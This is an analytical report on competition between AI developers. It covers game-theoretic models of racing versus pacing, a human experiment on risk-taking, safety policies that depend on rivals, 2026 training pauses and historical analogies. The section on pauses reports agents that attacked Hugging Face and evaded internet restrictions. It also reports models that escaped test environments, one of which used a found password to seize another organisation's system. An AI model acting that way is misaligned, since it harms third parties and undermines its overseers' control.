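Fudenberg and Koh asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, the companies can change speed at any moment and react to each other. Whenever the best system is ahead of safety knowledge, they risk a disaster that would permanently end profits for both.

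Whether two rival companies can keep pace with safety instead of racing depends on the size of that risk. Suppose that working at full speed raises a company's own profit by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the yearly risk is the same however far the best system is beyond the safe level. If both companies race, each one's profit grows by an extra 5 percentage points a year, which is half of the difference between 30% and 20%. If the yearly risk is below 5%, the extra growth outweighs it, and the companies can't sustain pacing.

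A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, 15 points (half of 30%). If the yearly risk is above 15%, slowing down is still worthwhile, so racing is no longer an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Between 5% and 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that slows while its rival races earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

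To start pacing, the leader gives up its lead by waiting for the follower to catch up. The two then advance together at the speed of safety research. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can still happen even when safety research is nearly as fast as development.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company can secretly work at full speed, and because systems are released some time after they are built, its rival will not react until the first of the new ones comes out. With the numbers above, a company that cheats for a year gains half a year's worth of full-speed work. If both companies also discount future profits at 15% a year, the paper's formula implies that they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about one year if the yearly risk of disaster is 6%, and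 up to nearly six years if the risk is 10%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased systems.

These results depend on the companies believing in the risk. If the true risk were 10% a year but executives thought it was 2%, they would race as if it were 2%. But the companies in the model count only their own lost profits, so executives who also cared about harm to other people would find pacing easier.

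### How much of the speed comes from wanting to be first?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two causes of racing: a lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and it wants to beat its rivals to a commercial prize. In his model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Half of the industry's value at the end is a prize that one lab wins. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning it.

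With Gan's numbers, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, with 0.25% from getting the money sooner and 2.5% from a better chance at the prize. One lab hurrying alone adds only a third as much danger as all three hurrying. So the labs keep speeding up until another month of haste by all three would add 8.3% to the total hazard, three times a single lab's gain. Under a common rule, they would stop when that figure reached 0.25%, because the rule would be based on the total danger and would leave their chances of the prize unchanged.

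| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule cuts capability research almost to nothing, yet the labs still finish in under six years. Computing power in the model doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a large amount of computing. For the same reason, cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months.

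If one lab alone adopted the common rule's research share, its rivals would slow from 50% to 35% and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds every lab. If every lab instead raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because the labs would respond by racing harder. Stafford and colleagues found a similar reaction to safer technology.

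Racing is riskier than the common rule because the prize rewards speed and because labs don't count all the danger from their own research. The share of the gap in risk due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the reward for speed first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it once labs already count all the danger from their own research closes only 39% of the original gap. Each cause makes the other worse, so there is no single correct division. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

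These percentages are the results of a model, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would choose that share. He therefore attributes to the contest any speed that his other assumptions don't explain. If real labs hurry because they think a catastrophe is unlikely, this attribution would be wrong.

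He also had each lab pick one research share and keep it throughout. Unlike the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, his labs can't promise to slow down as long as their rivals do, so his model leaves out one of the main ways rivals might restrain each other.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and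 players who tied split them.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even the 90% group had a strong incentive to take some risk. In a game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would have a 10% chance of a setback but would otherwise win the whole prize, for an expected payoff of 99 units.

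Both of the experiment's planned predictions failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as players with a maximum of 60%. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing the first results, and its members chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

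The claim in the paper's title comes from further analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The type of analysis the researchers had originally planned gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

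The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In one version of the analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the same estimates suggest instead that players who were ahead took more risks. Simpler versions, which assume that position has the same effect whatever the players did in the previous round, also suggest this, but their results are not significant.

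Part of the problem is that a player's position depended entirely on earlier choices. A player who was one step behind had chosen Unsafe two fewer times than the rival. Cautious players therefore tended to fall behind reckless ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of position and character.

The rules also gave losing players a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payment for Unsafe without risking one.

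Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, while the disasters in the models hurt everyone. The experiment provides some evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, and weaker evidence that falling behind may encourage risk in some situations. This is too little to settle whether followers are more reckless than leaders, a question the historical record also left open.

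Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10%, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. The researchers chose these strategies after seeing how people had played, so the simulation helps explain the experiment's results but is not an independent test of them.

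### Where the models agree and where they conflict

In most of these models, a competitor that slows down alone achieves little. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that chooses more safety than its lead allows loses to a less careful rival. The main exception is when the risk is so high that a competitor does better by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh, this happens when the risk is above 15% a year.

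The models differ on whether a larger lead makes a race safer. Under the formula Δ/*e*, it does, because the leader has no better use for its lead than safety and the follower gives up once winning is no longer worth the risk. A larger lead may not make the race safer if the follower is hostile and can deploy something crude but dangerous while still behind. And if being ahead is itself profitable, the leader may refuse to wait for the follower, which is how pacing begins in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

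Greater hostility between rivals lowers safety in the models of races for a single prize. But rivals who do each other more damage can have more to gain from stopping together, provided they can see and respond to each other's moves. In the example of the two companies, suppose each company's progress lowered the other's profit by 25% a year instead of 20%. Racing together would then bring them only 2.5 percentage points of extra growth instead of 5, and they could sustain pacing at a yearly risk of 2.5%.

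The same condition explains much of the conflict over information. In a race with one decisive choice, a team that learns its rival is close can only use that knowledge to cut its own safety. In a continuing contest, it can also use information to respond to cheating, and the threat of a response deters both sides from cheating. These two uses need different information, so an inspector who confirmed that a company was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how capable its systems were, might make cheating harder without telling rivals how close the race was.

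## Has competition changed how AI developers invest in safety?

Competition has changed what AI developers promise about safety. By early 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each published a safety policy in which some safeguards depend on what rivals do. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training or releases while rivals were close, which fits the idea of a race to the bottom less well than the policies do. Outsiders can't tell whether competition has raised or lowered the companies' total spending on safety, because the companies don't publish figures that can be compared from year to year.

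### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its voluntary policy for AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

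The clause makes much more sense for deliberate misuse than for accidents. A criminal who can't get help from OpenAI's system can use a careless rival's instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once such a rival exists. But if OpenAI loses control of its own system, another company's carelessness doesn't reduce the damage.

Another risk is that if several companies each promise only to be safer than the least careful one, they could all gradually lower their safeguards without breaking a promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether an adjustment meets that condition. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the option to loosen its safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

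Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic held out for longer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet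 arisen, so it gave up the commitment because of what it expected rivals to do.

The policy now contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
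- If all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match their overall precautions, and will delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in several of the formal models. The two promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably partly because AI research has been automated. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and under the current text it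 would "strongly consider" doing so.

Competition was not the only reason for the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company's risk reports less honest. Rivals add to this problem, because a pause hurts a company much more when others keep going.

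### Shorter testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, under pressure to release models quickly. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week to test a later model. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Shorter testing is not necessarily worse. OpenAI was automating many of its tests, and a company that releases models often may need to examine only what is new in each one. But six models a year, each tested for a week, would get six weeks of testing in total, compared with six months for GPT-4 alone. A one-week test would also have missed a problem that took two months to find, unless the automated tests were much better at finding such problems.

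These reports are the most direct evidence that competition reduced one kind of safety work, but they rely mainly on unnamed sources and cover only one company. OpenAI also grew and gained experience during those two years, so it could have shortened its tests for reasons unrelated to competition.

### Pauses after things went wrong

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in this training for models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

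OpenAI again paused some of its work in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

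Anthropic also had accidents, which it disclosed in its stock market filing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four Anthropic models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, where they stayed for 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the tests connected to the internet. An early version of one model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for a time.

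### Amodei's two claims about competition

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons why AI companies should slow down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was just as badly behaved could take over much of the internet. He also wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and worsen the risks of AI. His essay links to an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, so employees as well as executives were calling for a slowdown.

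Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that if companies coordinated their pace, they would have time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which implies that a company that slowed down alone would lose some of its advantage.

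Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also claims that competition can improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and writes that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He thinks the approach works best for a company that is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and the theory justifies his company's existence, so it needs independent support.

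OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised that his company would also accept embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer's safety commitment leading a rival to make the same one. But evaluators don't slow a company down by themselves, so matching the promise did little to weaken OpenAI's position in the race. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

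Some critics saw the proposal as a competitive move. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race for market share was dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can benefit when all companies slow down together, because its rivals are then less likely to overtake it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, later objected that only the existing leaders could afford the lawyers that Amodei's proposed rules would require (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). These objections are reasons to distrust the motive behind the proposal, but they don't show whether slowing down would make AI safer.

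### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

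Amodei announced a second restriction as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, in which case the waits would add 84 days. If a new generation arrived every three months, each wait would cover about 15% of the interval, and the actual slowdown would be smaller still because developers could keep using older models for research. A 90-day wait, by contrast, would be as long as the whole interval.

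Outsiders also can't check the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved the date, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

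The new products are weaker evidence against the delay than they may seem. Anthropic trained them earlier, so a late start to pretraining in the winter would not cause a gap in its releases until some months later.

### Incidents, pressure or a comfortable lead?

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Its Mythos model | About four months | A lead of several months, according to Amodei |
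| Summer | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had entered real systems |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| September | OpenAI | Other training and testing with tools for its most capable models | Until it trusts its new safeguards | Agents had evaded restrictions or probed government sites |
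| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | Poor results in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Incidents explain OpenAI's decisions best. Each decision followed an attack, an escape or a failed test, and OpenAI gave safety as the reason. Incidents also explain Anthropic's decisions in the summer. Amodei denied that an incident or a credible fear of one caused the November delay, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). But two months earlier, he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. A rival's accident had apparently made Anthropic more careful, an effect that the usual description of a race omits.

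Political and public pressure is harder to assess because it pointed in several directions. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety worries had already become mainstream after the hacks and after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Yet its shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, although they clearly did not panic.

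Anthropic's legal form gives it some protection from this kind of pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore defend a costly delay more easily than an ordinary company's directors could.

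Only the first row of the table fits well with a comfortable lead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. By autumn it was doubtful that Anthropic still led. Karpf thought it was winning in September, based on its profits and its success against OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thought it had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because users found its models less useful in practice, even though its revenue grew by 45% that quarter. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

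Anthropic delayed for about four months when it was well ahead and for at least six weeks when it was not. Two decisions can't establish a pattern, but they are what one would expect if a longer lead lets a developer do more for safety. They also show that the company's written policy is a poor guide to its behaviour. In November it delayed even though none of its promises to delay seems to have applied, since it had no significant lead and, by its own account, its models could not yet build their successors without people.

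Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not limit its pace unilaterally, except by accepting evaluators. He turned out to be partly wrong. He also noted that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. In November Amodei said it would be dangerous for any company to attempt full self-improvement without human involvement. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic stops at partial automation, but they show how the company describes competition to shareholders and to the public. Companies usually list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about rivals may be stronger than what the managers believe.

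A developer's cash may matter as much as its lead. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a late product even when it had little lead over rivals. A small company that had to raise money every few months might not survive the delay.

The public record probably makes both companies look more careful than they are, because developers have good reason to announce pauses for safety and to keep quiet about tests they skipped. The table includes no pause by a company that was falling behind, short of money and free of recent accidents. Such a pause would be much better evidence that competition had not weakened the company's safety work.

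### What companies spend on safety

OpenAI made the most specific promise. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The episode fits the claim that commercial pressure limits safety work, though Leike had just resigned in a dispute over priorities, and computing power was scarce throughout OpenAI.

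The best figures for late 2026 are on staffing. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and that more than 100 further moves were under way. These employees had been making models more capable or serving them to customers, so moving them is a real sacrifice. But "safety and related work" includes more than safety research, and without knowing how many people did such work before, an outsider can't tell whether 150 transfers doubled the effort or raised it by a tenth.

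Financial figures are less useful. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That total does not separate safety research from training and serving customers. One per cent of it is about $90 million, so safety spending could change by a large sum without anyone outside the company being able to tell. Amodei writes only that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising risks.

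Even under a good accounting rule, work that serves two purposes would be hard to classify. Protecting a model's weights keeps them from terrorists and competitors. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. A company under competitive pressure can raise its reported safety spending by relabelling such work as safety.

Delay may cost more than the work itself. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost nearly $800 million. At $1 million each per year, 150 transferred employees would cost $150 million a year. The 10% and the $1 million are invented, but the delay would still cost more under a wide range of assumptions.

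### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, alongside the main American developers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments on safety teams, testing and transparency. Signing required little of them, and outsiders have few ways to check whether they have kept their commitments.

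The Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba got a D−. The American companies Meta and xAI also got a D, so nationality does not explain the difference. All five low-graded companies were behind the leaders at the time, as one would expect if followers neglect safety to catch up. But Google DeepMind, one of the leaders, got only a C, and the grades depend heavily on what a company publishes. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 but did not publish detailed safety tests in a scientific journal until that September, so a grade given in the spring could not have reflected them.

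Regulation also shapes safety work more directly in China than in the United States. Since 2023, companies there have had to assess and register AI services that can influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The authorities care a great deal about politically sensitive content, so companies have to spend money controlling it no matter how hard they are competing. That spending does little to prevent a loss of control over advanced AI.

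Every pause in the table was at an American company. This is only weak evidence that Chinese companies don't pause, because they disclose less about their internal decisions and have fewer frontier models to hold back. The Chinese state press was hostile to Amodei's proposal. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip restrictions and tighter security, which might lead Chinese readers to see the proposal that way. The American and Chinese governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

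Chinese competition also affects American safety policy even when no Chinese company changes its behaviour. Amodei argues against stopping partly because of the danger that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. If one of those models reached the level that OpenAI classes as high-risk, its release would fall under OpenAI's 2025 clause, and OpenAI would have to decide in public whether to lower its own requirements.

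## Do the comparisons with past races hold for AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Others compare AI with Sputnik, electricity or nuclear arms control, and recommend quite different policies. For any of these comparisons to hold, AI and the past case must share the feature on which the argument depends, though they can differ in other respects. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that researchers use nuclear history for several purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike, such as finding mistakes to avoid.

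### The Manhattan Project

The best-known case for racing is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. At that speed, a two-year lead would be worth at least 20 years of progress at the old pace. His example of such a lead is the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The two armies were roughly equal in size, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000.

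Aschenbrenner also thinks a long lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it can control its systems, but one only two months ahead could not. Once the United States was certain to win, it would offer China a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous systems. He says the United States did the same with nuclear weapons, and calls this "the only path that’s been shown to work".

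The military part of the argument assumes that China would not share in the faster progress. If it did, an American lead measured in months would shrink as progress sped up. Aschenbrenner writes that someone could pass on the most important methods in a one-hour call, and that Chinese spies could easily get into American AI companies. He therefore wants much tighter security as well as speed. But the army guarded the Manhattan Project, and Fuchs still gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

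Iraq is also a poor stand-in for China, because it had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could find China's submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones, and shoot down any remaining missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks China could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on a network that an AI could attack. Nobody can yet test whether superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces.

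Even a huge military advantage may not let a country get its way. In work for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Iraq is also evidence that better technology can win battles, since American technology quickly destroyed its army in 1991 and again in 2003. But after the second victory, the United States could not control the country.

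The nuclear precedent fits Aschenbrenner's plan badly, because the treaty that worked came from an interest the rivals shared rather than from the American monopoly. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed that an international agency control all dangerous nuclear work, and said it would give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when five countries had the bomb and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. The two superpowers drafted it together because neither wanted more nuclear states. American protection did help persuade allies such as West Germany to go without the bomb, so part of Aschenbrenner's claim stands.

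### DeepSeek and Sputnik

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison is strongest as a point about complacency. Sputnik showed Americans that a country they had thought backward was a serious rival, and the United States responded by founding NASA and spending more on science education.

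Unlike Sputnik, which was the first satellite, R1 was not the first model of its kind. Arbel and Tokson note that OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, four months earlier. DeepSeek was therefore in the position of the United States in January 1958, when the Americans quickly caught up with the Soviet breakthrough by launching their own first satellite four months after Sputnik.

DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, whereas the Soviet Union kept its rocket secret. Meta reportedly set up several teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. The Chinese model therefore helped American developers in a way that Sputnik did not help NASA.

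The comparison doesn't show what the United States should do. Some people took R1 as a reason to cut regulation and speed up. Several analysts, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), concluded instead that the United States should slow China down with tighter export controls. R1 is weak evidence about whether the controls work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with the first American limits. The American government did not restrict it until October 2023.

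Sputnik also led American officials to make a serious mistake. Within five weeks of the launch, an expert panel sent President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles.

### Rivals who were not racing

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, has warned that a country can rush a dangerous technology to beat a rival that isn't trying to build it. His two main cases are the German atomic bomb and the missile gap (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

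German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many of the physicists who urged the United States to build a bomb had fled the Nazis. They had good reason to fear that Germany was ahead. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme. Its physicists and armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. In 1944 the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American gross domestic product, and no other country had a serious bomb programme.

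The Bulletin article concedes that the scientists were right to hurry, given what they knew in 1942. Better intelligence might not have stopped them. By late 1944 some at Los Alamos knew that Germany had no bomb, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that several of the others later blamed the project's lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. Before the first test, for example, the physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead while some thought a small risk remained.

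The missile gap was a plainer mistake. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union could have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear war planner, later wrote that a secret 1961 estimate put the number at four, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, but by either count the United States was ahead.

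The Bulletin article attributes the early arrival of intercontinental missiles to this false alarm. That overstates its effect, because the United States had already given the missiles top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The alarm had more effect on the size of the American force. Large programmes are hard to stop even after the reason for them has gone, and the government kept building after it learned the alarm was false. By the late 1960s it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos.

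Belfield may have picked cases that fit his argument, since governments have also underestimated their rivals, as General Groves did with the Soviet bomb and Soviet leaders did with Apollo. Belfield accepts that his examples can't show which mistake is more common, and says he meant them as a warning. Finding out would require listing all the races that governments believed they were in and comparing those beliefs with what the other side was doing at the time.

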